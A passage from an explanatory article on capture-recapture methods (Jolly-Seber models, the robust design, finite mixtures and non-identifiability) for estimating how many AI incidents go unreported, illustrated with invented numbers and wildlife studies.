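- the detectabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, one for each quarter.

Consider the history 010, an incident that reporters captured only in the second quarter. It could have been reportable in the first quarter, escaped capture and remained, or it could have entered in the second. After its capture it could have left, or it could have stayed and escaped capture in the third quarter. The probability of the history covers all of these routes:

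P(010) = [b₀(1 − p₁)φ₁ + b₁] × p₂ × [(1 − φ₂) + φ₂(1 − p₃)]

As an invented example, suppose 50% of the incidents enter in the first quarter and 25% in each of the other two, with retention at 0.75 and detectability at 0.4 throughout. The first bracket is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 0.475, and the last is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7. The probability is 0.475 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.133, so about 13% of all incidents should have this history.

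The model also needs the probability of 000, the history of incidents that nobody captured. Let χ₁ be the chance that an incident reportable in the first quarter escapes capture in both later quarters, and χ₂ the chance that one reportable in the second quarter escapes capture in the third. The last bracket above is χ₂, so χ₂ = 0.7. An incident present in the first quarter either leaves before the second or stays, escapes capture there and then escapes capture in the third quarter as well, so:

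χ₁ = (1 − φ₁) + φ₁(1 − p₂)χ₂ = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.565

Adding up the three possible quarters of entry gives the probability that reporters never capture an incident:

P(000) = b₀(1 − p₁)χ₁ + b₁(1 − p₂)χ₂ + b₂(1 − p₃) ≈ 0.42

If reporters captured D different incidents with histories h₁ to h_D, the full likelihood is:

L = N! / [D! (N − D)!] × P(000)^(N − D) × P(h₁) × P(h₂) × … × P(h_D)

The factorials count the ways to choose which D of the N incidents were captured. The next term is the probability that all the others were never captured, and the remaining terms are the probabilities of the observed histories. Fewster explains that we can estimate N by dividing the number of captured incidents by the overall chance of capture. If reporters had captured 460 different incidents in this example, the estimate would be 460 / 0.5755, or about 800.

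A study of eight quarters has 23 unknowns: eight detectabilities, seven retention probabilities, seven free entry probabilities and N. Analysts usually simplify the model, for example by giving every interval the same retention probability. They can also use finite mixtures to let detectability differ between unobserved classes of incident.

### One quarter's total and the whole study's total

In Jolly and Seber's formulas, N is the number of incidents reportable in one quarter, but in the likelihood it is the total number reportable at some point in the study. That total is 800 in the invented example, and the first-quarter population is 800 × 0.5 = 400. Three quarters of those incidents remain in the second quarter and another 200 enter, making 500. The same calculation gives 575 for the third quarter. The three quarterly populations sum to 1,475, which is more than 800 because many incidents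 are counted two or three times.

The total for the whole study also grows with the study's length. The 200 new entries in each later quarter are a better measure of the quarterly rate of new incidents than 800 divided by three, because the 400 reportable in the first quarter include any that entered earlier and were still reportable.

Even the total of 800 omits incidents that become reportable after one sampling occasion and stop being reportable before the next. Nichols and Hines distinguish two definitions of a super-population. The broader one includes every member present at any time during the study, while the narrower one includes only members present on a sampling occasion. The likelihood estimates the narrower total, so its new entries are net entries. Gross entries also include the short-lived incidents.

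Arnason and Schwarz estimate gross entries by assuming that members arrive at a steady rate and leave at a steady rate. If an incident enters when a fraction u of the interval remains, its chance of lasting until the next occasion is φ^u. The average of this chance over the whole interval is (φ − 1) / ln φ, where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing net entries by that average gives:

gross entries = B × ln φ / (φ − 1)

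With retention of 0.75, the correction factor is 1.15. It raises the 200 net entries in each of the two later quarters to 230, and the study total from 800 to about 860. With retention of 0.2, gross entries would be twice net entries.

The correction is probably too small for AI incidents. If most stories fade in their first weeks but a few last for years, the long-lived ones dominate the estimate of retention because they provide most of the repeat captures. The formula then underestimates how many incidents vanish quickly. The correction also fails if many incidents arrive together just before or just after a sampling occasion.

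Frequent sampling reduces the need for a correction. *Using Open Robust Design Models to Estimate Temporary Emigration from Capture-Recapture Data* (Kendall and Bjorkland, 2001) made no correction for hawksbill turtles on an island off Antigua. Observers searched the beaches every night from June to December, and a female usually came ashore to lay about five times a season, roughly 14 days apart. Few turtles could therefore come and go between samples.

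News databases also collect reports continuously, so an analyst can use captures from the whole quarter instead of a short sampling window. No incident then falls into a gap between windows. But an incident that is reportable for three days is far less likely to be captured than one reportable for three months, and this unequal detectability lowers the estimate. Shorter periods would reduce the inequality, but each would contain fewer captures.

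### Why the first and last quarters are uncertain

Jolly and Seber's formulas can't estimate N for the first or last quarter, because they need m, which requires an earlier quarter, and r and z, which require a later one. Montana State University's *Estimating abundance & recruitment with mark-recapture methods* gives an example with six trapping sessions between June and December. The population estimates for the second to fifth sessions are 74, 59, 62 and 55 animals, and new entries can be estimated only for the three intervals between those sessions. With four quarters of AI incidents, an analyst could estimate N for the second and third quarters, and new entries only for the interval between them.

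The likelihood includes the first and last quarters, but the data are too limited to separate their unknowns. Suppose reporters captured an incident in the second quarter of a three-quarter study. The probability that it remains reportable and they capture it again in the third is φ₂ × p₃. If they don't capture it, there is no later quarter in which to learn whether it had left. The data therefore determine only the product of retention and detectability.

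That uncertainty also affects the number of new incidents. The first column of the table shows the invented example above. The second keeps the same values for the earlier quarters but changes those for the third.

| Third quarter | Original values | Alternative values |
|---|---|---|
| Retention from the second quarter | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Detectability | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| New entries | 200 | 133 |
| Reportable incidents | 575 | 383 |
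| Total for the study | 800 | 733 |

Both columns predict the same number of incidents with every history that reporters can observe (148 with the history 001, for example), so no amount of data of this kind could show which column is right.

The first quarter has a similar problem, because a missed incident looks the same as one that had not yet entered. In the example, 400 incidents with a detectability of 0.4 yield 160 captures in the first quarter, but so would 200 incidents with a detectability of 0.8. With the higher detectability, fewer missed incidents carry over, so fitting the same histories requires 350 new entries in the second quarter instead of 200. An error in the first quarter's detectability could therefore produce an apparent surge in incidents near the start of a study.

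Arnason and Schwarz showed how large such errors can be. They calculated the expected counts for an artificial population sampled six times, and gave those counts to their program with detectability fixed at 1 in the first and last samples. The program estimated that about 548 members had entered between the first two samples, when the true number was 100. It also estimated retention before the last sample at 0.4 instead of the true 0.8. Yet its estimate of total entries was about 1,901, 5% below the true 2,000, so the estimated total can be close to the truth even when other estimates from the same model are badly wrong.

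Extra assumptions can remove the ambiguity. Nichols and Hines mention assuming that detectability is equal in the first two periods and equal in the last two. Arnason and Schwarz also tried a single detectability for all six samples, although the true values ranged from 0.45 to 0.55. This small error barely affected the estimated total, which was about 2,010, but it distorted the timing of entries, with estimates of 51 instead of 100 for the first interval and 345 instead of 250 for the second.

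These assumptions are risky for AI incidents because public attention to AI changes quickly. If the alternative values in the table were correct, an analyst who assumed detectability had stayed at 0.4 would report 200 new incidents in the latest quarter when there were only 133. Readers are likely to care most about the latest quarter, but quarterly histories alone provide the least information about it.

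### Several reporters in each quarter

The overlap between reporters within each quarter is a better source of information. Kenneth Pollock proposed a similar approach for animal populations in 1982, now called the robust design. Biologists sample on two timescales, for example on several consecutive days each year, and treat the population as closed during those days and open between years. Montana State University's *Robust Design* outlines the analysis. Closed models estimate the population in each main period, an open model estimates retention between periods, and the two together give the number of new entries.

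For AI incidents, the main periods can be quarters, and separate reporters can replace the days. An incident's history then has a block of digits for each quarter. With three databases, 110 000 101 means that the first two databases captured the incident in the first quarter, none did in the second quarter, and the first and third databases did in the third quarter. The simpler model would reduce this history to 101 and discard how many databases captured the incident.

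The extra digits can distinguish between the two columns in the table above by showing how many incidents the databases share. Both columns predict that reporters will capture 230 different incidents in the third quarter. Suppose two databases made those captures. If each captured 130 and they shared 30, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 130 × 130 / 30, or about 563, which favours the original values. If each captured 141 and they shared 52, the estimate is about 382, which favours the alternative.

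According to *The 'robust' capture-recapture design allows components of recruitment to be estimated* (1993), the design estimates population size, survival and recruitment for all periods of a study. It is also more robust to unequal detectability than traditional Jolly-Seber estimators, because an analyst can choose from the many closed models that allow for unequal detectability. The improvement depends on enough overlap within each quarter. Fewster expects the design to perform well if animals have a high enough chance of recapture within a main period, but warns that this condition may be hard to meet.

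Using databases in place of days requires the databases to capture incidents independently, which they may not do. It also requires the population to be closed within each quarter, but new incidents appear every day. If an incident becomes reportable in the last week of March, every database has little time to capture it before the quarter ends. This makes the estimate too low, as does any difficulty that reporters share. Kendall and Bjorkland relaxed the closure assumption by allowing each turtle to arrive and depart once within a season. An analyst could do the same for incidents by dividing each quarter into weeks or months, if there were enough captures to estimate the extra unknowns.

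The robust design can also handle what ecologists call temporary emigration, in which incidents leave the population and later return. *On the use of secondary capture-recapture samples to estimate temporary emigration* (1995) explains that with only one sample per period, the chance of being temporarily absent cannot be separated from the chance of capture. Suppose each of the 250 incidents in the earlier hypothetical quarter had a 0.8 chance of being active, regardless of its past, and reporters captured half of the active ones. They would capture 250 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 100 incidents, and the Jolly-Seber model would estimate detectability at 0.4. Its estimate of 250 would include about 50 dormant incidents that nobody would have reported that quarter.

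Overlap between reporters within the quarter could separate the two, because it would show an active population of 200 with a detectability of 0.5. Both totals are useful, but for different questions. The 200 are the incidents that better reporting could have found that quarter. The 250 also include inactive incidents that a future lawsuit or investigation might revive.

Dormancy is a bigger problem when it depends on the past, because the basic model then gives biased estimates of retention as well as detectability. Hawksbill turtles that breed in one year seldom breed in the next, so Kendall and Bjorkland let a turtle's chance of being present depend on whether it was present the year before. Incidents may follow a similar pattern, with a burst of coverage, a long silence while a case goes through the courts, and a second burst at the verdict.

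Detecting that an incident was dormant in a quarter takes many chances of capture in that quarter. Fewster describes an animal that biologists caught often in three main periods but missed on all ten days of another, which suggests that it was absent. If ten independent reporters each had a 0.4 chance of capturing an active incident, all of them would miss it only 0.6% of the time. Three reporters would all miss it 22% of the time, so a blank quarter in three databases is weak evidence that an incident was dormant. An analyst could still estimate the overall rate of dormancy from many such histories, but could not tell which incidents were dormant.

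## Finite mixtures for incidents that differ in detectability

Some AI incidents are easier to detect than others, but the Lincoln-Petersen formula and the basic Jolly-Seber model assume that all incidents are equally easy to detect in a given period. A finite mixture accounts for these differences by dividing incidents into a few classes, each with its own detectability. Nobody observes which class an incident belongs to, so the analyst estimates the size and detectability of each class from the capture histories.

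### What a single class conceals

Suppose a population of 1,000 incidents contains 200 conspicuous incidents with a detectability of 0.5 and 800 obscure ones with a detectability of 0.05. Two independent reporters each find 140 on average, 100 conspicuous and 40 obscure. On average, they share 50 conspicuous incidents but only 2 obscure ones, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 140 × 140 / 52, or about 377. The estimate mostly reflects how well the reporters cover conspicuous incidents, because those make up nearly all the overlap.

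Extra rounds of reporting don't remove the problem. Over five occasions with the same detectabilities, reporters find about 375 different incidents. A closed model with one class estimates a total of about 439, which implies that 64 incidents are missing, when 625 actually are. The standard error of this estimate is only about 11, so its 95% interval lies far below the true total of 1,000.

The table compares the average numbers of incidents in this example with those that the fitted one-class model predicts.

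| Times captured in five occasions | Average number | One-class prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (not observed) | *625* | *64* |
| 1 | 194 | 151 |
| 2 | 80 | 141 |
| 3 | 63 | 66 |
| 4 | 31 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 |

The one-class model predicts too few incidents with a single capture and too few with four or five. This excess of observed incidents at both ends is a reason to suspect unequal detectability. With only two reporters, an analyst can't check for this pattern because the formula fits any data perfectly.

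### The mixture likelihood for a closed population

James Norris and Kenneth Pollock applied mixtures to closed populations in 1996, and Shirley Pledger developed a general family of such models in 2000. In the simplest version, a share w₁ of incidents has detectability p₁ on every occasion, a share w₂ has detectability p₂, and so on. With two classes and K occasions, the probability that reporters capture an incident exactly j times is:

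P(j) = K! / [j! (K − j)!] × [w₁ p₁^j (1 − p₁)^(K − j) + w₂ p₂^j (1 − p₂)^(K − j)]

The factorials count the ways to arrange j captures among K occasions. Each additional class adds a term of the same form to the second bracket. In the invented example, the probability of no captures is 0.2 × 0.5⁵ + 0.8 × 0.95⁵, or about 0.625.

If f₁ incidents have one capture, f₂ have two, and so on, the likelihood of these counts is:

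L = N! / (f₀! f₁! … f_K!) × P(0)^f₀ × P(1)^f₁ × … × P(K)^f_K

Here f₀ is the number of missing incidents, N minus those captured. The two-class model has four unknowns: N, the share of incidents in one class, and the detectability of each class. Fitting it to the average counts in the table recovers the true total of 1,000.

Real counts vary around those averages, and the mixture estimate is very sensitive to this variation. The two-class model is correct here, but with five occasions its standard error is still about 700. A 95% interval, calculated on a logarithmic scale for the missing incidents, runs from roughly 480 to 4,100. We learn how detectable the obscure incidents are mainly from those that reporters capture twice, and these make up only about 17 of the 80 incidents with two captures.

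Ten occasions would reduce the standard error to about 90. Reporters would then capture a typical conspicuous incident about five times and would seldom capture an obscure one more than twice, so the classes would be much easier to separate. For AI incidents, this favours dividing the data into more periods, provided that detectability in each period doesn't fall too far and incidents stay reportable throughout.

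### Fitting the classes step by step

One way to find the values that maximize the likelihood is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating class membership and updating the model:

1. Guess the share and detectability of each class.
2. Use those guesses to calculate P(0), and estimate the number of missing incidents as D × P(0) / (1 − P(0)), where D is the number captured.
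3. Calculate the probability that each incident, captured or missing, belongs to each class.
4. Count each incident fractionally towards each class, and recalculate the shares and detectabilities.
5. Repeat from the second step until the likelihood stops rising.

For the counts in the table, the analyst might first guess that half the incidents are conspicuous, with a detectability of 0.4, and half are obscure, with a detectability of 0.1. These guesses imply 188 missing incidents. They also imply that an incident with one capture has a 44% chance of being conspicuous, because 25.9% of conspicuous incidents and 32.8% of obscure ones would have exactly one capture. For an incident with three captures, the chance is 97%.

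Dividing each class's fractional captures by five times its fractional membership gives new detectabilities of 0.41 and 0.099, and the share of conspicuous incidents becomes 0.48. The estimated total rises only from 563 to 570, so the algorithm needs many rounds to approach 1,000. An analyst who stops when the total seems to have settled may stop far too early. Software can also maximize the likelihood directly with general search methods, which are often faster.

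At the end, an incident with one capture has a 16% chance of being conspicuous, and the procedure never assigns it firmly to either class. Assigning incidents to classes before fitting the population model would ignore that uncertainty and make the final interval too narrow. In *Finite mixtures in capture-recapture surveys for modelling residency patterns in marine wildlife*, Caruso, Alaimo Di Loro and colleagues (2023) make this objection to an earlier two-step analysis of dolphins and instead estimate class membership and population size together.

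### Classes in an open population

In an open population, classes can differ in retention as well as detectability. Pledger, Pollock and Norris (2003), in *Open Capture-Recapture Models with Heterogeneity*, allowed for both differences in a model that begins at each animal's first capture and treats that capture as given, so it estimates retention and detectability but not N. They published a version for the whole super-population in 2010. Yu (2015), in *The Use of Mixture Models in Capture-Recapture*, sets out the likelihoods of both models.

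The version for the super-population calculates the probability of a history separately for each class, then averages the results in proportion to the class shares. For the history 010 from the previous section, the formula is:

P(010) = Σ w_c × [b₀(1 − p₁c)φ₁c + b₁] × p₂c × [(1 − φ₂c) + φ₂c(1 − p₃c)]

The symbol Σ means we add the terms for all classes, and the subscript c marks values that belong to one class. The entry probabilities b₀ and b₁ have no subscript c because in this version we assume that incidents in every class arrive in the same pattern over time.

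This invented example uses the same conspicuous fifth and obscure four-fifths of incidents, with retention probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. In each class, 50% of incidents enter in the first quarter and 25% in each of the next two. The history 010, meaning an incident reported only in the second quarter, then has a probability of 0.131 for a conspicuous incident and 0.024 for an obscure one, or 0.045 overall. Reporters miss 28% of the conspicuous incidents and 93% of the obscure ones, or 80% of all incidents.

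Conspicuous incidents are 20% of the population but 71% of those captured. This makes incidents seem to last longer than they do, because the average retention probability is 0.78 among captured incidents but 0.58 among all incidents. A model that starts from first captures describes the captured group, so it can overestimate retention for the whole population.

These models usually put each incident in one class that determines both its detectability and its retention. *Heterogeneity Open Models*, a help page for the widely used capture-recapture program MARK, describes this arrangement for the 2003 model. Its author doubts that differences in survival normally matter for animals. Differences in retention almost certainly matter for AI incidents, since a minor chatbot error may attract attention for a day and a wrongful death for years.

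A shared class for detectability and retention is reasonable if conspicuous incidents also stay reportable longest. It can also represent the reverse, as when little-known incidents persist in court records. If both patterns occur, the analyst needs to divide incidents by detectability and retention separately. Two levels of each produce four classes. Yu fitted a model of this kind to male possums, and one class had an estimated share of zero, so the data did not support using all four.

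Differences in retention can also look like differences in detectability. Yu reanalysed the 2003 paper's data on 448 brushtail possums, trapped in a New Zealand valley every February from 1980 to 1988. For the 175 females, a model with two detectabilities and one retention probability fitted as well as a model with one set of detectabilities and two retention probabilities. Both had a log-likelihood of −365.58.

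The likely reason is that one class consisted of possums that researchers never saw again after their first capture. A possum that left immediately would have the same capture history as one that became almost impossible to catch. An AI incident that appears in one news story is ambiguous in the same way. This ambiguity affects the estimated total, since a class that is hard to detect implies more missing incidents than a class that is easy to detect but soon disappears.

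### What simulations show about bias

Caruso and colleagues tested open mixtures with simulations based on bottlenose dolphins near the mouth of the Tiber. They distinguished residents that almost never leave, part-time residents that come and go, and transients that visit once, briefly. Their model has two retention probabilities, a low one for transients and a high one for the rest. It also makes part-time residents undetectable on randomly chosen occasions. A model of AI incidents might similarly distinguish long-running scandals, cases that return to the news with each court hearing, and stories that disappear within a week.

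The researchers generated 50 artificial populations for each study length and fitted their model and ten alternatives. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true super-population. In the three-class flexible model, every class has its own detectability and retention, while in the dolphin model some values are shared between classes.

| Sampling occasions | One class | Dolphin model | Flexible model with three classes |
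|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 96% | 84% |
| 20 | 28% | 96% | 62% |
| 30 | 0% | 86% | 40% |
| 40 | 0% | 92% | 20% |

In longer studies, the one-class model gave narrower intervals around totals that were too low. Its average error at 40 occasions was 14% of the expected population. The flexible model's estimates were too high, with an average error of 41%. Caruso and colleagues attribute this to the extra detectabilities, which inflate the estimated number of animals that were never seen. The dolphin model's average error was 4%.

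Models that let detectability vary but kept a single retention probability also did badly in long studies. At 40 occasions, between 24% and 64% of their intervals contained the true total. Adding classes for detectability was therefore not enough when the populations also differed in retention.

The dolphin model had a large advantage because the researchers used it to generate the data. Its success shows how useful correct knowledge of the classes can be, but no comparable research describes the classes of AI incidents. The flexible model's failure is more worrying for incident analysts, who may be tempted to let everything vary because they know so little.

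### When reporters specialise

Unequal detectability can also make the estimate too high. Suppose 500 incidents are road accidents and 500 are wrongful decisions by public agencies. Reporter A follows transport and captures 40% of the accidents but only 5% of the wrongful decisions. Reporter B follows the courts and captures 5% of the accidents and 40% of the wrongful decisions.

Each reporter finds 200 incidents in its own field and 25 in the other, a total of 225. Both find the same 500 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 10 accidents and the same 10 wrongful decisions. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is therefore 225 × 225 / 20, or about 2,531, more than two and a half times the true total of 1,000.

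A single formula covers both this example and the 200 conspicuous and 800 obscure incidents. For large samples, the ratio of the Lincoln-Petersen estimate to the true total is:

estimate / N = (average p_A × average p_B) / average (p_A × p_B)

Here p_A and p_B are an incident's detectabilities for reporters A and B, and the averages are over all incidents. If the same incidents are easy for both reporters to detect, the denominator is larger than the numerator and the estimate is too low. If the incidents that are easy for A to detect are hard for B, the estimate is too high. The ratio is 0.14 × 0.14 / 0.052 = 0.38 in the first example and 0.225 × 0.225 / 0.02 = 2.53 in the second.

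When the records show which field each incident belongs to, separate estimates for each field solve the problem. The estimate for accidents is 200 × 25 / 10 = 500, and the same calculation gives 500 wrongful decisions. A mixture is useful when the records don't show the relevant difference, such as whether a victim knew a journalist.

Many mixture models cannot represent reporters that specialise in certain classes of incident. These models add a class effect and an occasion effect on the logit scale, where the logit of a detection probability p is ln[p / (1 − p)]. If we replace occasions with reporters, one reporter can be more thorough than another, but a class that is easier for one reporter to detect must be easier for all of them. To represent specialisation, the model needs an interaction, which gives every combination of class and reporter its own detectability.

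This is a latent-class model, in which "latent" means unobserved. For J reporters, it gives a history with digits h₁ to h_J the probability:

P(h) = Σ w_c × q₁c × q₂c × … × q_Jc

Each q is the detectability for that reporter and class if the digit is 1, or one minus the detectability if the digit is 0. The multiplication assumes that reporters are independent within a class. They can still be strongly associated across the whole population, because classes differ in detectability. Reporters that copy from each other violate the assumption, because they are associated even within a class.

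A model with two classes and two reporters has six unknowns (N, one class share and four detectabilities), but two reporters supply only three counts. Three reporters supply seven counts for eight unknowns, so the AIID, AIM and AIAAIC alone could not support an unrestricted two-class model. Four reporters supply 15 counts for ten unknowns. Having enough counts is necessary but doesn't guarantee that they determine N.

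A fourth reporter also makes specialisation easier to recognise. If A and B each gained a colleague with the same interests and detectabilities as their own, the two transport reporters would share about 81 incidents, giving a Lincoln-Petersen estimate of 623. Pairing either transport reporter with either court reporter would still give 2,531. An analyst who saw this pattern among four real databases should not average the estimates, because the pattern is evidence about the classes.

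### Several peaks in the likelihood

The likelihood of a mixture model often has several peaks. A search for the maximum moves uphill from its starting values, so it may stop at a lower peak. Efford (2025), in *Finite mixture models in secr 5.2*, warns that the estimates from such a peak are wrong, and that small changes in the starting values can produce very different results.

A search can also stop before it reaches any peak, as happened with the possum data. The published fit of one two-class model had a log-likelihood of −848.38, but Yu's calculations show that the likelihood was still rising at those estimates. Yu searched from 200 starting points and found a peak at −842.34, where the observed histories are about 420 times as probable as under the published fit. The less detectable class made up about 30% of possums in both fits, but its estimated detectability in Yu's fit was 0.46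 instead of 0.94 in the second year and 0.06 instead of 0.70 in the third.

The estimated probability of retention between the second and third years also rose, from 0.71 in the published fit to 0.86 in Yu's. An analyst of AI incidents who made a similar error could wrongly conclude that stories fade quickly, when reporters had instead missed many that were still reportable.

The search is even harder when each class has a separate detectability on each occasion. Yu fitted such a model with three classes to the possums twice, using different mathematical constraints, and obtained log-likelihoods of −836.5 and −833.0. Both versions allow all 24 recapture probabilities (eight years by three classes) to vary freely, so they describe the same model and should have the same maximum. Yu attributes the difference to the constraints, but at least one search must have stopped before reaching the maximum.

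Efford suggests comparing the likelihood peaks directly. For two classes, the analyst fixes the share of one class at 0.01, finds the best fit for the remaining unknowns, and repeats this for shares up to 0.99. A graph of the resulting likelihoods shows the separate peaks, and only estimates from the highest one are acceptable. Pledger earlier advised fitting a model with more classes as a check. If the larger model has a lower maximum likelihood than a smaller model it contains, the search has failed to find the larger model's true maximum.

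Two equally high peaks in the likelihood can be harmless. Every two-class solution has a counterpart with the labels swapped and the same likelihood, because it doesn't matter whether the conspicuous incidents are called class 1 or class 2. But a Bayesian analysis averages many plausible solutions, so it may mix the two classes together. Caruso and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring one class to have a lower retention probability than the other.

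### Choosing the number of classes

Adding a class never worsens the fit if the search finds the highest likelihood, so analysts need a rule for deciding when the improvement justifies the extra unknowns. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) equals twice the number of unknowns minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower values are better. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead multiplies the number of unknowns by the natural logarithm of the sample size. With 375 captured incidents, BIC adds 5.9 for each unknown, compared with 2 for AIC.

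For the 1,000 invented incidents observed over five occasions, a model with two classes is clearly better than a model with one. The second class adds two unknowns but raises the log-likelihood by about 32, so AIC falls by about 61 and BIC by about 53. The choice would be much less certain if the incidents differed less in detectability or if there were fewer of them.

Two classes may be too few, as with the possums. The 2003 analysis included at most two classes, but Yu tried up to four. The table gives AIC for models with constant retention and detectability that varies by year and class.

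| Classes of detectability | Females | Males | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 767.1 | 992.6 | 1,769.7 |
| 2 | 753.2 | 959.5 | 1,711.8 |
| 3 | 751.3 | 949.4 | 1,699.8 |
| 4 | 755.2 | 953.4 | 1,702.6 |

The three-class model has the lowest AIC in every column, although for females its AIC is less than 2 below that of the two-class model. Efford, however, considers it unlikely that anyone will ever have enough data to support more than two classes. The possum study had nine occasions and 448 animals, many of them caught repeatedly. AI incident data with a few databases and mostly single captures would be less informative.

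The number of occasions also limits the number of classes. Yu cites a 2006 proof by Hajo Holzmann and colleagues that the closed mixtures in Pledger's family need at least twice as many occasions as classes, so five occasions allow two classes and two occasions allow only one. Yu found that the same rule was sufficient for the open models in the thesis, though some of them needed fewer occasions.

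Within that limit, AIC and BIC often choose the wrong number of classes in simulated capture-recapture data. One reason is that their usual derivations don't cover comparisons between models with different numbers of classes. A one-class model is a two-class model in which one share is zero, and the detectability of the empty class has no effect on the likelihood. The usual derivation of the likelihood-ratio test doesn't cover this case either.

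A more serious problem is that these criteria measure how well a model fits the observed histories, while the estimate is meant to count unobserved incidents. Adding a class of incidents that reporters almost never capture would barely change the fit, however many incidents the class contained.

Caruso and colleagues used WAIC, a Bayesian relative of AIC, to choose among their 11 models. In simulations with ten occasions, WAIC selected the model that had generated the data 6% of the time. This rose to 50% with 20 occasions and 88% with 40. With ten occasions, 52% of the selected models had a single retention probability. The researchers explain that in such short studies, a dolphin that visits briefly looks much like one that is exceptionally hard to detect.

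Daniel Manrique-Vallier's 2016 method does not require the analyst to fix the number of classes in advance. It uses a Bayesian latent-class model with room for many classes and a prior distribution, called a Dirichlet process, that divides the population among them in sequence. The first class gets a random fraction of the population, the second gets a random fraction of what remains, and so on, so later classes tend to be tiny unless the data support larger ones. Each reporter has a separate detectability in each class, which lets the model represent reporters that specialise in certain kinds of incident.

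The resulting estimate of N averages over many plausible numbers and sizes of classes, and its interval reflects uncertainty about both. This is better than reporting the interval from one selected model, which treats the number of classes as known. The estimate still depends on the prior distribution and on the assumption that reporters are independent within each class.

An analyst also should not interpret the selected classes as real types of incident. Efford answers "Probably not" to the question of whether such classes have biological reality, and treats them as a convenient way to represent variation. An estimate that 80% of AI incidents belong to an obscure class would not mean that AI causes two distinct kinds of harm.

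Efford gives an example of how poorly a mixture model can estimate its classes. In a simulated data set of 76 equally detectable animals, the two-class model had an AIC 3.4 higher than the one-class model, so AIC correctly favored the one-class model. The 95% interval for the share of one class in the two-class model ran from almost 0 to almost 1. If an analyst had fitted only that model, the estimated shares of 22% and 78% would have looked like evidence of two real classes.

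### Continuous variation instead of classes

Detectability may vary continuously across incidents. A beta-binomial model draws each incident's detectability from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1. A logistic-normal model draws the logit of detectability from a normal distribution. Both models have two unknowns besides N, one for the average and one for the spread, while a two-class mixture has three.

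For open populations, MARK includes a model by Olivier Gimenez and Rémi Choquet that gives each animal its own random offset in detectability and retention, drawn from a bell curve. The probability of a history is then an average over that curve, which the program approximates with a weighted sum at a limited number of points. The calculation resembles a mixture with many classes, but the bell curve sets their relative positions and shares, so only the curve's centre and width are estimated from the data.

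Yu compared seven closed models on 23 data sets, mostly of animals. A continuous model had the lowest AIC in 14 cases, a two-class model in five, a one-class model in two, and a combination of a single class and a beta distribution in two. The differences in AIC were often trivial. For 52 voles trapped over five occasions, the values for three continuous models and the two-class model ranged from 26.1 to 26.4.

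The choice of distribution matters because the models differ in how many almost undetectable incidents they allow for. A logistic-normal density falls to zero as detectability approaches zero, so it allows for few such incidents unless its spread is very wide. A beta density can rise steeply near zero, and a finite mixture can place a whole class of incidents at any low value. Incidents with detectability near zero produce the fewest captures, so the data constrain this part of the distribution least, even though it most affects the estimated number of undetected incidents.

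## Why different totals can fit the same data

Capture histories describe only the incidents captured at least once, while the total, N, also includes those never captured. A mixture model uses the captured incidents to estimate how many were missed by assuming how detectability varies among incidents. Under different assumptions, populations of very different sizes can produce the same data.

### Two thousand nearly invisible incidents

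The invented population in the previous section had 200 conspicuous and 800 obscure incidents, observed on five occasions. Suppose it also contained 2,000 incidents with a detectability of 0.001, such as unfair credit decisions that almost nobody traces to an algorithm. Each would have about a 0.5% chance of being captured at least once, so reporters would capture about ten of them. The table compares the average counts with and without these incidents.

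| Times captured in five occasions | Original 1,000 incidents | With 2,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (not observed) | *625.3* | *2,615.3* |
| 1 | 194.2 | 204.1 |
| 2 | 79.6 | 79.7 |
| 3 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The total triples, but the observed data change by only ten more single captures. Chance alone typically moves that number by about a dozen in either direction. A two-class model fitted to the average counts in the last column estimates a total of about 1,090, which is about 1,900 too low. No realistic test of fit would detect the error, because the model matches each observed count to within a hundredth of an incident.

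The error has no upper limit. An extra 20,000 incidents with a detectability of 0.0001 would also add about ten single captures, but they would bring the true total to 21,000.

Whether more data would help depends on the kind of data. Cheng, Eck and Crawford (2019), in *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set*, distinguish between taking more samples from a fixed population and studying a larger population. A population ten times as large would multiply every count in the table by ten and leave the proportions unchanged. More sampling occasions would eventually expose the hidden incidents, but reporters would need about 690 occasions for an even chance of capturing an incident with a detectability of 0.001.

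### Identical counts from different distributions

The two columns above differ slightly, so an enormous data set could in principle distinguish them. But Link showed in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (2003) that reasonable models can predict essentially identical observations from populations of substantially different sizes.

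Link's clearest example, in a reply printed with *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006), compares two populations over four capture occasions. In the first, three quarters of the members have a detectability of 0.25 and the rest have 0.75. In the second, detectability follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and 3/2, which puts many members close to zero. The table applies the example to 650 captured incidents.

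| Times captured in four occasions | Two classes | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 | 280 |
| 2 | 180 | 180 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 | 70 | 70 |
| 0 (not observed) | *203* | *630* |
| Total | *853* | *1,280* |

The expected proportions are exactly equal, so data from four occasions could not show which total is right, however many incidents were observed. The chance that reporters capture a random incident on two particular occasions is the average of the squared detectabilities. For three occasions it is the average cube, and for four it is the average fourth power. With four occasions, the expected counts therefore depend only on N and the averages of the first four powers of detectability.

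In Link's beta population, each average is two thirds of its value in the two-class population. For example, average detectability is 0.25 instead of 0.375, and average squared detectability is 0.125 instead of 0.1875. Making the beta population one and a half times as large as the two-class population offsets these lower averages exactly.

Analysts often exclude members with zero detectability by saying that their estimate covers only the observable population. Excluding the almost undetectable members as well can still leave different totals that fit the same data. Link (2004) shows this in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* with two distributions in which every member has at least a 5% chance of capture over six occasions. One spreads detectability evenly between about 0.01 and 0.76, and the other has three classes. Both predict the same proportions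 of captured members caught once, twice, and so on up to six times, but for every 100 members captured, the first implies 22 missing and the second 15.

Two standard distributions can disagree even more about the total. For five capture occasions, Link found a logistic-normal and a beta distribution whose observed proportions agree to within about 0.001, yet the logistic-normal implies 83 missing members for every 100 captured and the beta implies 156.

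### What fixing the number of classes achieves

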